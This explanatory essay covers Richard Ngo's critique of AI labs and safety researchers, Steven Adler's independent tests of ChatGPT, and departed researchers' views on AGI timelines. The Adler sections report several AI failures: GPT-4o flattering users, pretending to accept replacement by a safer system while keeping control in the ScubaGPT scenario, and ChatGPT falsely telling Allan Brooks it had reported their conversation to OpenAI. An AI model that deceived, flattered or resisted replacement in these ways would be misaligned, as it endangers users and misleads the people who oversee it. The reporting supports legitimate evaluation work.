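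Many readers thought it good that Anthropic exists, since a company worried about AI takeover now leads the field and may support a pause. Ngo suspects that this reasoning is circular. A company that believes it is more responsible than its rivals will think that falling behind them is bad for the world, so it will never sacrifice much for a pause. He would feel better about Anthropic if it had made scientific breakthroughs in alignment. One commenter gave an example that is awkward for both sides. By holding Claude back in 2022, Anthropic may have let OpenAI become the company that the public and politicians listen to, so the restraint that Ngo praises may have weakened the more careful lab.

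Wei Dai objected that Ngo was too kind to the older researchers he contrasts with the labs. For years, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, which Dai considers at least as bad as the labs' strategy. Ngo replied that MIRI's plan failed safely because its first step was to understand how intelligent agents work, and the institute never got past it. That is a real advantage over a plan that starts by building a stronger model, though it comes partly from the difficulty of MIRI's first step.

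### His rules, and the cost of following them

Ngo wants to give up "alignment research" as a rallying cry and to promote careful science by people of high integrity. He suggests several rules for deciding what to work on:

- Treat a claim that some work will do good "on the margin" like a claim that an investor can ride a bubble and sell before it bursts.
- Choose as if many other people will make the same choice.
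- State publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and say so when they change.
- Be willing to give up money, prestige or power.

The third rule is the most practical. Ngo thinks that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic not push capabilities forward, employees and outsiders could have held him to it when the company began pushing them. As it was, no employee publicly resigned over the change.

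The second rule does not always support Ngo's conclusions. One critic argued that if everyone who fears AI stayed away from the companies that build it, the people left inside would be less careful. The call for deeper science has a similar problem, because a real understanding of intelligence would probably also help people build it. Ngo believes such work favours alignment but acknowledged that he had not yet explained why.

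Jan Kulveit, of the Prague research group ACS, described the disadvantages of restraint. In early 2023 his group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking, but published nothing about these ideas and worked on theory instead. He wrote that nobody gives credit for holding back, and that ACS struggled for years to keep staff and raise money. He added that people listen to Kokotajlo partly because he once worked at OpenAI, and that he might have gone unnoticed if he had been more principled and never joined.

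Ngo accepted that this applies to him too. His time at OpenAI gave him money and an audience, and he said it should make people more sceptical of him and his advice. He hopes that a few leaders will make such sacrifices, though he is not trying to persuade everyone to. He also hopes that a small community which rewards restraint will achieve more in the end.

A final group of critics wanted the field to work more deliberately with money and power. One argued that AI now attracts investment on the scale of whole economies, and that better conduct among researchers will not change that. In this critic's view, safety advocates should learn from the nuclear industry, epidemiology and financial regulation. They should also promote their proposals to politicians and executives while there is political will to act, because even a flawed regulator has more influence than a blog post.

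Ngo objects to people who care about alignment gaining power only when they do it under false pretences or without the integrity to match. He also fears that if campaigners don't understand politics well, others will turn their proposals against them. For example, a law presented as a pause could leave one party, or the president's favourite lab, in sole control of AI. But new norms for researchers would not stop such a law from passing, and Ngo says he is still trying to understand politics well enough to know what would.

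## Steven Adler's independent tests of ChatGPT

Ngo's charge against safety researchers depends partly on memory and on guesses about what would have happened without them. Readers can check more of Steven Adler's work. Since leaving OpenAI, he has run his own experiments on ChatGPT and studied one user's full record of conversations with it. He publishes the results in his newsletter, Clear-Eyed AI.

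Adler worked at OpenAI for about four years. According to Roots of Progress Institute's *Steven Adler*, he led teams including the one for dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do serious harm. He gives the examples of testing whether ChatGPT can trick users into accepting insecure code or persuade them to vote a certain way. MATS's *Steven Adler* adds that he led tests of whether AI systems could do useful AI research, and later worked on ways for people to prove online that they are real without giving up their privacy. Fortune reported in January 2025 that he called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" when he announced his departure.

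Adler knew how a lab tests its models, but he no longer had a lab's access. He used the models available to any customer and, in one case, a transcript from a user, so he saw far less than auditors would under Brundage's plan.

### The flattering update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users or agree with them even when this was inaccurate or against their interests. Users posted conversations in which ChatGPT praised absurd business ideas and congratulated people for stopping their medication. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* described the replies as excessively fawning, even when nothing in the conversation called for agreement. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

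OpenAI trains such an update on examples of good answers, then with reinforcement learning, which combines several scores called reward signals. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* quotes the company's explanation that this may have "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

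Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs make up a share w of the total, the two answers score:

- honest: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.7 − 0.3w
- flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

Training favours the honest answer until w, the weight of user feedback, exceeds 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. A developer could therefore increase that weight for some time without seeing any harm.

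OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, as did an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway. OpenAI later acknowledged that none of its launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem, because people often enjoy flattery and their reactions would have counted in the update's favour.

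OpenAI promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates. Willison found the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, which he compared to a good engineering report on a system outage.

### Whether OpenAI had fixed it

Adler wanted to know what a sycophancy test would have shown and whether the problem had really gone away. He published *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* on 8 May 2025, less than two weeks after the rollback. He thought OpenAI should obviously have had such a test, but feared that preventing misbehaviour might be much harder than the world could manage.

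In tests of this kind, the tester asks a model the same question several times and changes only the opinion the user expresses. For example, one user says they prefer the first of two plans and another prefers the second. A model that recommends whichever plan the user prefers is sycophantic, and one that recommends the other plan each time has overcorrected. A model that judges the plans on their merits gives both users the same answer.

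Adler concluded that OpenAI had not reliably fixed ChatGPT and might have overcorrected. In his newsletter, he called the results "extremely weird" and wrote, "We’re a long way from making AI behave."

A model that overcorrects by disagreeing reflexively still bases its answer on the user's opinion, and it can be wrong more often than one that always agrees. If users are right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a model that always agrees with them is also right 70% of the time, while one that always disagrees is right only 30% of the time. AI Productivity later described users' complaints that ChatGPT pushed back on correct statements. These complaints cannot show how common the behaviour is, since people rarely report ordinary conversations.

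The wording of a test matters a great deal. Syco-bench, an independent set of tests, measures sycophancy in four ways:

- how far a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument;
- how much its position moves towards the user's;
- whether it prefers an idea because the user had it;
- whether it plays along with delusional statements.

Models' scores differ substantially on each test, but a model's score on one test is a poor predictor of its scores on the others. Syco-bench suggests that the tests may capture separate aspects of sycophancy, or that some may not measure it well. Either way, a developer could improve a model's score on one test without fixing most of its sycophancy.

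Adler had warned of something similar a week before he published his tests. After the April update, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives before a conversation. Goldman (2025) compared leaked versions and found that OpenAI had first told the model to match the user's "vibe" and later told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Adler told Goldman that such an instruction might instead teach the model "don’t be sycophantic when it’ll be obvious". He thought nobody could fully solve the problem yet, because it is a side effect of how companies train models to be helpful and controllable.

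Adler's results applied to ChatGPT as it was in early May. By then OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same model name. A customer who repeated the test a month later might have been testing a different model without knowing it.

### ScubaGPT and the safer replacement

In June 2025 Adler tested whether GPT-4o would put its own survival ahead of a user's. In one experiment he told it to play ScubaGPT, software that divers might rely on for their safety, and said that a safer system would replace it. Zeff (2025) reported in *ChatGPT will avoid being shut down in some life-threatening scenarios* that GPT-4o could either allow the replacement or pretend to allow it and stay in control without telling the user.

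Adler also cast the model as software that helped people with diabetes control their blood sugar, flew an aircraft, or helped plan how to keep soldiers safe in battle. Audacy's *ChatGPT could self preserve even at the risk of it's user* quotes his conclusion that ChatGPT shut itself down in some of these simulations, as one would hope, but in others would "just pretend, even at the cost of the user’s safety".

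In Adler's tests, GPT-4o stayed in control up to 72% of the time. Under another framing, it did so only 18% of the time, according to Best of AI's *ChatGPT will avoid being shut down in some life-threatening scenarios* (2025). The 72% figure is the share of tries under the framing that produced the worst result. iAfrica wrote that the model refused to hand over control "in up to 72% of scenarios", which could suggest instead that most of the scenarios went badly.

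A model that picked at random between two options would keep control half the time, so GPT-4o leaned towards keeping control at 72% and clearly towards giving it up at 18%. This difference counts against reading the result as a survival instinct, because a strong and steady wish to survive would probably not depend so much on how someone described the situation. Even the 18% rate is not very reassuring for a diver, since it means nearly one failure in five.

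A tester needs a comparison to show that GPT-4o was protecting itself in particular. The tester could ask it whether to replace some other program with a safer one, offering the same two options. If GPT-4o often kept the old program too, it might favour existing software or the more dramatic ending. Swapping the order of the options would show whether it tended to choose whichever came last.

Many people object that experiments like this are role-play. No diver was in danger and no replacement was waiting. Adler had told GPT-4o to play a part, and companies train language models on text that includes many stories about AI refusing to be switched off, so the model may have been writing a plausible continuation of the story.

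That is a good reason not to infer what the model wants, but a weaker reason to ignore its behavior, because companies that build products on a language model also begin by assigning it a role. A real diving assistant would run on instructions much like Adler's. His experiment lacked the other parts of a real deployment, such as actual sensor readings, a long working history and a command that would really stop the replacement. A test that included those would be better evidence about deployed software, and an outsider with enough time could build one.

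Adler also noted a difficulty in interpreting the 72% figure: ChatGPT almost always recognises the ScubaGPT scenario as a test when shown it and asked. The figure may overstate the danger if the model chose the deceptive option as part of a game, knowing that nobody was at risk, or understate it if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Recognising a test when asked also doesn't show that the model had recognised it when it chose.

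OpenAI's more advanced o3 did not show the behaviour, so the failure was not common to all of OpenAI's models in June 2025, but it did affect GPT-4o, the model most people were using. Adler suggested that the difference might be due to deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches a model to reason about OpenAI's written safety policies before it answers. GPT-4o answered without this step. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because o3 reasons at length about everything and differs from GPT-4o in other ways.

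Zeff reported that OpenAI did not immediately comment and that Adler had not shown the company his work before publishing it. Adler recommended better monitoring for this kind of behaviour and more rigorous testing before release. He considered the tendency a real concern but not yet catastrophic.

### Allan Brooks and the million words

Adler next studied the case of a real person, Allan Brooks, so role-play was not an issue. Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, used ChatGPT to discuss thought experiments. Over 21 days in May 2025, he came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could change the world, and that the technology the world depends on was in imminent danger. He kept asking whether it was true. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, most of them psychiatrists, note that ChatGPT assured him more than fifty times that the discovery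 was real. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him escape the delusion.

The New York Times published Brooks's story that summer. Adler read it, contacted Brooks and obtained the full transcript, which was longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. The transcript ran to about a million words over 300 hours, an average of more than 14 hours a day for three weeks.

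Adler published his analysis in early October. He was most disturbed by an exchange near the end of the conversation, when Brooks had realised that the discovery was false and wanted OpenAI to know what had happened. ChatGPT said it would pass the conversation to OpenAI for review, then repeatedly assured Brooks that it had. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to do this. In *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, Wilkins writes that Adler began to doubt his own expertise. He knew from four years at the company that ChatGPT could not report itself, but the replies were so insistent that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the feature after he left. An ordinary user would have been unlikely to realise that the replies were false.

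The false assurance could also have caused harm because someone who believes a safety team already has the case has less reason to contact one. Brooks did write to OpenAI's support staff directly, and received several automated messages before he reached a person.

Adler then checked whether software could have detected the problem. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released classifiers, programs that label whether a message shows a particular feature, such as confirming the user's feelings. He ran some of them on a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages to Brooks. They marked more than 85% as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

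If Adler drew the 200 messages at random, the sampling error on the 85% figure for agreement would be about five percentage points either way, or two standard errors of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 2.5 points. The sample size is therefore not a serious weakness. How often the same classifiers flag ChatGPT's messages in harmless conversations matters more, since a person planning a birthday party may also get a great deal of agreement. The figures show that the classifiers flagged many of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, but they can't show on their own how well the classifiers would distinguish his conversation from millions of others.

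False alarms would be a practical problem for OpenAI. If 0.07% of 800 million weekly users (560,000 people) were in serious trouble, a detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would correctly flag 532,000 people and wrongly flag about 8 million. Only about one flag in sixteen would be right. These error rates are invented, but even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. OpenAI could reduce the number of false alarms by also counting hours of use, since few people talk to a chatbot for 14 hours a day. For most flagged users, it could take only mild steps, such as suggesting a break.

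Adler's recommendations mostly fit this approach. He wanted OpenAI to use its classifiers, and told Fortune (2025) that the classifiers had been cut off from the company's wider safety work. He also suggested that chatbots answer honestly about what they can do, and that companies employ enough support staff and encourage people to start new conversations more often. OpenAI has said that its safeguards work less well in long conversations.

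OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, with advice from mental health experts. The changes included directing people to professional help and encouraging breaks during long sessions. By then GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, and ChatGPT could send sensitive conversations to a reasoning model.

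One transcript cannot establish what caused Brooks's breakdown. Researchers at Columbia told Columbia Magazine that they had no reason to think chatbot use alone can cause psychosis, and suspected that the reported cases involved people who were already close to serious mental illness. Brooks's lack of a psychiatric history is weak evidence against this in his case, though people can be vulnerable without a diagnosis. Adler's criticism does not depend on what caused the breakdown, because ChatGPT gave Brooks false information about his mathematics and about what it had reported to OpenAI.

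### "Prove it"

In mid-October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems linked to ChatGPT, so it would relax some restrictions and, from December, allow erotica for age-verified adults. Adler replied in a New York Times essay on 28 October. He had led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, when sexual role-play was already causing trouble on its systems. He argued that people deserved more than the company's word that it had dealt with the risks, and asked it to prove it.

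The day before, OpenAI had estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as Santa Clara University reported. According to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*, about 0.15% of users talked to ChatGPT about suicide in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. OpenAI also announced a 65 to 80% reduction in the share of responses that fell short of its own standards.

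Adler credited OpenAI with releasing the numbers but noted that it had not compared them with earlier months. A single month's data cannot show whether things are getting better. Only OpenAI knows the April rate of possible psychosis or mania, but if it had been 0.1% of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, that would have been 500,000 people. A fall to 0.07% by October would be an improvement in the rate, but the number of people affected would have risen by 12% because ChatGPT had more users.

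The 65 to 80% reduction has a different limitation, because it measures how well the model responds, not how many people are in trouble. It also depends on OpenAI's definition of a bad response, and by that definition 20 to 35% of the earlier failures remained.

Adler wanted OpenAI to report its mental health figures on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. He noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish regular reports on how they deal with harmful content. He explained in a newsletter post, quoted by Santa Clara University, that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company." A fixed schedule would make this harder because OpenAI would also have to publish when the figures were bad.

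A company that published regular reports could still change its definitions. OpenAI's percentages depend on which conversations its classifiers count as signs of psychosis, and a slightly stricter rule could lower the figure without helping anyone. The reports would therefore need to keep the same definitions or show results under both the old and new ones. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's counting unless an auditor could check it.

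In October OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. This partly fills the gap the April update exposed. But these tests show how a model answers prepared difficult messages, not how often people actually get into difficulty, which is what Adler was asking.

### What someone outside OpenAI can find out

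Adler's studies show that ordinary access is enough to find a failure. If a model picks the deceptive option in a diving scenario, anyone with the same prompt and model can try to reproduce the result, and OpenAI can't dismiss it as a misunderstanding of confidential data. The transcript was even stronger evidence of failure, because it recorded what had already happened to a customer.

Only the company has the information needed to estimate how common a failure is. Academic researchers lack it too. A team that included Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT had no special access to AI companies' data, so it had chatbots play people in distress, based on 18 publicly reported cases. Pataranutaporn told a journalist, in an article hosted by MIT Media Lab, that this was a kind of first step in the absence of better data and high-quality studies of people. Publicized cases are presumably among the worst,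 and a chatbot may poorly imitate a person who is losing touch with reality.

Simulations are more useful for comparing models, since every model can be tested with the same imaginary user. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London invented a user with symptoms of psychosis. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reported that Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more careful. This independently supports OpenAI's claim to have improved, though the study that eWeek covered found that ChatGPT-5 could still reinforce delusions. Gemini had helped Brooks, so its result here also shows that one conversation is weak evidence about a whole product.

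Outsiders must also choose which version of a product to test. Programmers usually reach a model through an interface that leaves out the chat app's system prompt and its memory of earlier conversations. Tests run this way are cheap and easy to repeat, but they may miss behaviour that appears only in the app. OpenAI thinks memory can make sycophancy worse, and a conversation as long as Brooks's is hard to imitate with a few short prompts.

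OpenAI has since removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, despite protests from users who were attached to it. This ended most people's exposure to the model that appears in all of Adler's studies, but it also means that nobody can repeat his tests on the product as it was. Goedecke suspects that newer models have become better at flattering people who dislike open praise, by disagreeing with them in ways that don't make them feel stupid. This would be hard to test. Adler has warned that training might teach a model to flatter only when nobody would notice, in which case the usual tests would miss it.

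Adler has continued to press OpenAI for evidence, including in a recent essay titled "OpenAI’s rogue-hacking investigation leaves major questions unanswered". He can raise such questions from outside the company, but OpenAI has the records that would answer them.

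## Departed researchers who expect AGI later or doubt language models

Five prominent researchers who have left large AI labs see faults in language models that would remain if OpenAI replaced the version of ChatGPT that failed Adler's tests with a newer one trained in the same way. Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever helped found OpenAI. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist. Richard Sutton, coauthor of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, helped lead a DeepMind office in Canada until DeepMind closed it in 2023. David Silver led the DeepMind team behind AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016.

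People often group the five together as sceptics, which merges two claims: that AGI is further off than the leading labs suggest, and that language models cannot become AGI, however large they get. Karpathy made only the first claim. LeCun is surest of the second, and his dates are less unusual than his reputation suggests. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. That October he wrote on social media that it would take several years, if not a decade, and that Altman's forecast was about the same, though LeCun thought it could also take much longer.

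| Researcher | Forecast | Can language models lead to AGI? | Work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | About a decade to make agents work (October 2025) | Yes, as the base for further parts | Anthropic, since May |
| Sutskever | 5 to 20 years to AI that learns as well as a person (November 2025) | Not with present training methods | Safe Superintelligence (SSI) |
| LeCun | Several years to a decade, perhaps much longer (October 2024) | No | AMI Labs |
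| Sutton | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040, 10% never (a talk from before ChatGPT) | No | University of Alberta, Keen Technologies |
| Silver | No date | Not by learning from human data alone | Ineffable Intelligence |

### Karpathy's decade of agents

In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, a podcast interview published on 17 October 2025, Karpathy explained why he spoke of "the decade of agents" when others in the industry were announcing the year of agents. By an agent he meant something like an employee or an intern. He used coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive, but he didn't think they could do an intern's job, because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer well and didn't remember what people told them. He thought these problems were difficult but solvable.

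Karpathy's ten-year estimate came from intuition. He had spent about 15 years watching how people's predictions about AI turned out, and he said that when he averaged it all out, "it just feels like a decade to me." Patel titled the episode "AGI is still a decade away", which is a fair paraphrase if an AI that can do an employee's job counts as AGI.

Karpathy's most specific complaint was about memory. A language model starts every conversation with the same weights. Karpathy compared its context window, the text it is currently processing, to a person's working memory, and what it learned in training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. People seem to move the day's events into long-term memory while they sleep, and models have no equivalent step. He imagined a model that would review what had happened, generate practice material from it and use that to train a small set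 of weights for each user. Researchers call the ability to keep learning in this way continual learning, or learning on the job.

Karpathy also thought reinforcement learning was a terrible way to learn, though better than what came before it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a maths problem and three reach the right answer. Training reinforces every step of those three attempts, including any wrong turns. A minute of work yields only one piece of information, which is whether the answer was right. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would go back over the solution and work out which parts had helped.

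His practical evidence was nanochat, a small copy of ChatGPT that he had just written in about 8,000 lines of code. Coding agents were good at routine parts and helped him with Rust, a programming language he knew less well. On the rest, they hindered him more than they helped. For example, he had written his own routine to keep eight processors in step, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. Patel pointed out that forecasts of a sudden takeoff rely on AI automating AI research, which is full of unusual code. Karpathy agreed that this was why his timelines were longer. His evidence came from one project by an exceptionally good programmer, though, and he was judging the agents of autumn 2025.

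None of this made Karpathy doubt language models. At OpenAI he had worked on an early agent that operated web pages with a mouse and keyboard. It failed because random clicking almost never earned a reward it could learn from. Today's agents work better because developers start from a language model that already contains a great deal of knowledge. He expected that in ten years AI would probably still consist of giant neural networks trained in broadly the same way.

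He changed his mind about coding agents within two months. In December he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared the new agents to a powerful alien tool. The post did not withdraw his ten-year forecast or suggest that models had begun to learn on the job, so what 80,000 Hours called a complete reversal was one only in his judgement of coding agents.

In May 2026 Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic's pre-training team, which handles the large training runs that give Claude its core knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Quartz (2026) quoted his view that the next few years of language models would be "especially formative" and reported that he would build a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. In October 2025, he had given AI's weakness at this kind of work as a reason to expect AGI later.

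### Sutskever and the end of scaling

In *Ilya Sutskever*, published on 25 November 2025, Patel asked Sutskever how long it would take to build a system that could learn as well as a human and, as a result, become superhuman. Sutskever answered "5 to 20" years, or between 2030 and 2045. The near end is close to Brundage's "next few years", so only part of Sutskever's range is a long timeline.

Sutskever said that researchers spent 2012 to 2020 trying many ideas to see what worked, then spent about 2020 to 2025 scaling up one recipe, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Companies saw scaling as a safe investment because more data and computing power reliably gave a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the field was returning to research,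 this time with very big computers.

Sutskever thought the fundamental problem was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to something new. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thought models were like a more extreme version of the first.

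This could explain why models did so well on tests while their economic effect lagged behind. Companies design practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and he suspected that their staff drew on the tests they wanted a new model to do well on. If models also generalise badly, they will improve more on those tests than on anything else. He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when someone points out the second.

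Sutskever accepted that evolution may have prepared people to learn quickly in sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. This might help explain how a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are far too recent for evolution to have shaped us for them, so he concluded that people may simply have a better way of learning. The argument is suggestive, but people may do mathematics with much older abilities, such as reasoning about space and quantity, so evolution could still have given them a head start.

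Sutskever said he had many opinions about what the missing principle was, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. He runs SSI, which competes with other labs, so he has an obvious reason for secrecy. But the secrecy also means that nobody outside SSI can judge the most important part of his case.

He expected present methods to "go some distance and then peter out", though they would keep improving and could still earn companies enormous revenue. He envisioned a system like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but can go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He thought widespread use of such systems could bring very rapid economic growth. Karpathy disagreed and expected AGI to blend into the 2% annual growth of the past two and a half centuries. At that rate an economy takes 35 years to double, so there would be no takeoff by Christiano's criterion.

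### LeCun's world models

LeCun thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what will happen next and what the system's actions would change. Language models learn from text, which he thinks leaves out most of what a small child knows about objects, weight, and cause and effect.

He supports this with an estimate of how much data each receives. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in

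16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

A large language model might train on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about three bytes each, or 6 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has seen about twice as much data, and a person would need many thousands of years to read the text. But most of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, so the number of bytes greatly overstates the information. Children born blind also grow up to reason normally. LeCun replies that the repetition in what a child sees is useful, because a learner can only discover patterns in data that contains them.

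His alternative is to train a model on video to predict a simplified description of the next scene rather than every pixel, so it can ignore details that nobody could foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. In June 2025 his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which had learned from more than a million hours of video. After training on another 62 hours of robot data, it could guide a robot arm to pick up and place unfamiliar objects with a success rate of 65 to 80%. That is a good result from very little robot data, but it is still far from human-level AI.

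LeCun left Meta late in 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds world models and raised about $1 billion in early 2026. He remained as skeptical of language models after leaving, telling the Financial Times in January 2026 that they were basically a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

### The compounding-error argument

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is mathematical. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In slides from 2023 he called such models "doomed" because their mistakes accumulate. If each step is right with probability 1 − e, and the steps are independent, the chance that a chain of n steps contains no mistake is

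P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Each step is right | 20 steps all right | 100 steps all right | Length at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 12% | Under 0.01% | About 7 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | About 693 steps |

The arithmetic is correct, and it explains why an agent that looks competent for a few minutes can be useless for a day's work. For small e, the length in the last column is about 0.69/e, so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can work about ten times as long. Under this formula, long tasks are impossible only if the error rate stops falling. According to 80,000 Hours, coding agents suddenly became useful in late 2025 because companies had trained better models with more data and computing power, and mistakes at each step became rare enough for people to delegate long tasks.

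The argument also assumes that one mistake ruins the whole answer, but models can often notice an error and go back. Suppose a model gets 10% of its steps wrong but finds and repairs nine out of ten of those errors. Only 1% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of getting through 20 steps rises from 12% to 82%, even though the model's first attempts are no better. Correction works best when something outside the model, such as a program that runs the code, detects the mistake. It can still fail because a repair can introduce a new error, as in Sutskever's example of the two alternating bugs.

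Errors are also not independent. 80,000 Hours reported METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks of the length at which a model succeeds half the time, the model completes about a third every time, a third some of the time and a third never. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, tasks of equal length would all have about the same chance of success. This pattern suggests that failure depends heavily on whether a task contains something the model cannot do, as well as on its length.

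This helps with the tasks a model can do and hurts with the rest. With three attempts at each task, counting any success, a model's 50% success rate would rise to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, if the attempts were independent. Under METR's rule, with a 50% chance on the middle third of tasks, it would rise only to about 62.5%, because extra attempts don't help with the tasks the model always fails.

LeCun can fairly defend the formula by replying that a system which drafts, checks and revises is no longer the simple text predictor he criticised. He has also called searching through strings of words a wasteful way to reason. But the companies he calls mistaken build such systems out of language models, so the formula gives them little reason to stop.

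### Sutton and Silver on learning from experience

In April 2025 Silver, then at DeepMind, and Sutton published the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that AI which learns by imitating people will struggle to go beyond what people know, and that the supply of good human data is running out. For example, an AI trained on the writings of 5,000 years ago might have explained the movement of objects by the spirits inside them. It would have had to test its ideas against the world to find out that this was wrong.

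They wanted agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. Rewards would come from measurements, such as a user's heart rate for a health assistant or carbon dioxide levels for a climate project, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. Their leading example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to identify which ones worked.

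Silver and Sutton criticized how companies train AI, but their criticism doesn't imply that AGI is far away. They gave no date for AGI, and they thought existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation for superhuman agents.

Sutton went further than the joint essay in a September 2025 interview with Patel, arguing that language models were the wrong starting point because they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and have no goal in the world to judge success by. Silver has been less strict in practice, since AlphaProof started from a language model. He left DeepMind in early 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning and has raised about $1 billion.

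Patel put Sutton's case to Karpathy, describing animals as thrown into the world and having to make sense of it without labels. Karpathy answered that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built in a great deal. Developers cannot rerun evolution, and he called pre-training a "crappy" but workable substitute. Patel objected that human DNA is far too small to list every connection in the brain, so evolution must pass on a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed. He thought pre-training gives a model both knowledge and the ability to learn from the material it is given. He also thought the knowledge might hold the model back, so he wanted to remove much of it and keep the ability to learn. His remaining disagreement with Sutton was mostly about the best starting point.

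### How the claims fared in 2026

The strongest evidence against the compounding-error argument came from mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to 80,000 Hours, this was an ordinary language model with no special training in mathematics and no mathematical software. It listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture, ruled them out one after another and pursued the last until it worked. If early mistakes doomed a long chain of reasoning, this method should have failed, because most of the approaches it tried were dead ends.

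Larger results followed in November. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog. This problem, open since the late 1970s, is an algebraic analogue of the question of whether P equals NP. Both proofs have computer-checkable versions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, also appeared that month.

These proofs also count against Karpathy's view that models do badly outside familiar territory. They do not refute Sutskever, who granted in 2025 that models were better than the average person at mathematics and claimed only that they were worse at learning it. He could still be right about learning if a model needs vastly more practice than a mathematician to reach the same level. Silver and Sutton could even take some credit for the proofs, since mathematics offers the kind of reward they recommended,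 in which a checker decides whether an answer is right without relying on human opinion.

By July, according to 80,000 Hours, the best models often completed software tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours, and the length of task they could finish half the time was doubling every four months. Agents that can do this are not "slop", the word Karpathy used in October 2025. But METR measured task length by timing people who had never seen the code before. Someone who already knew it might need as little as a tenth of the time, or about two and a half hours for a 24-hour task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, which does not necessarily mean that its research was eight times as fast.

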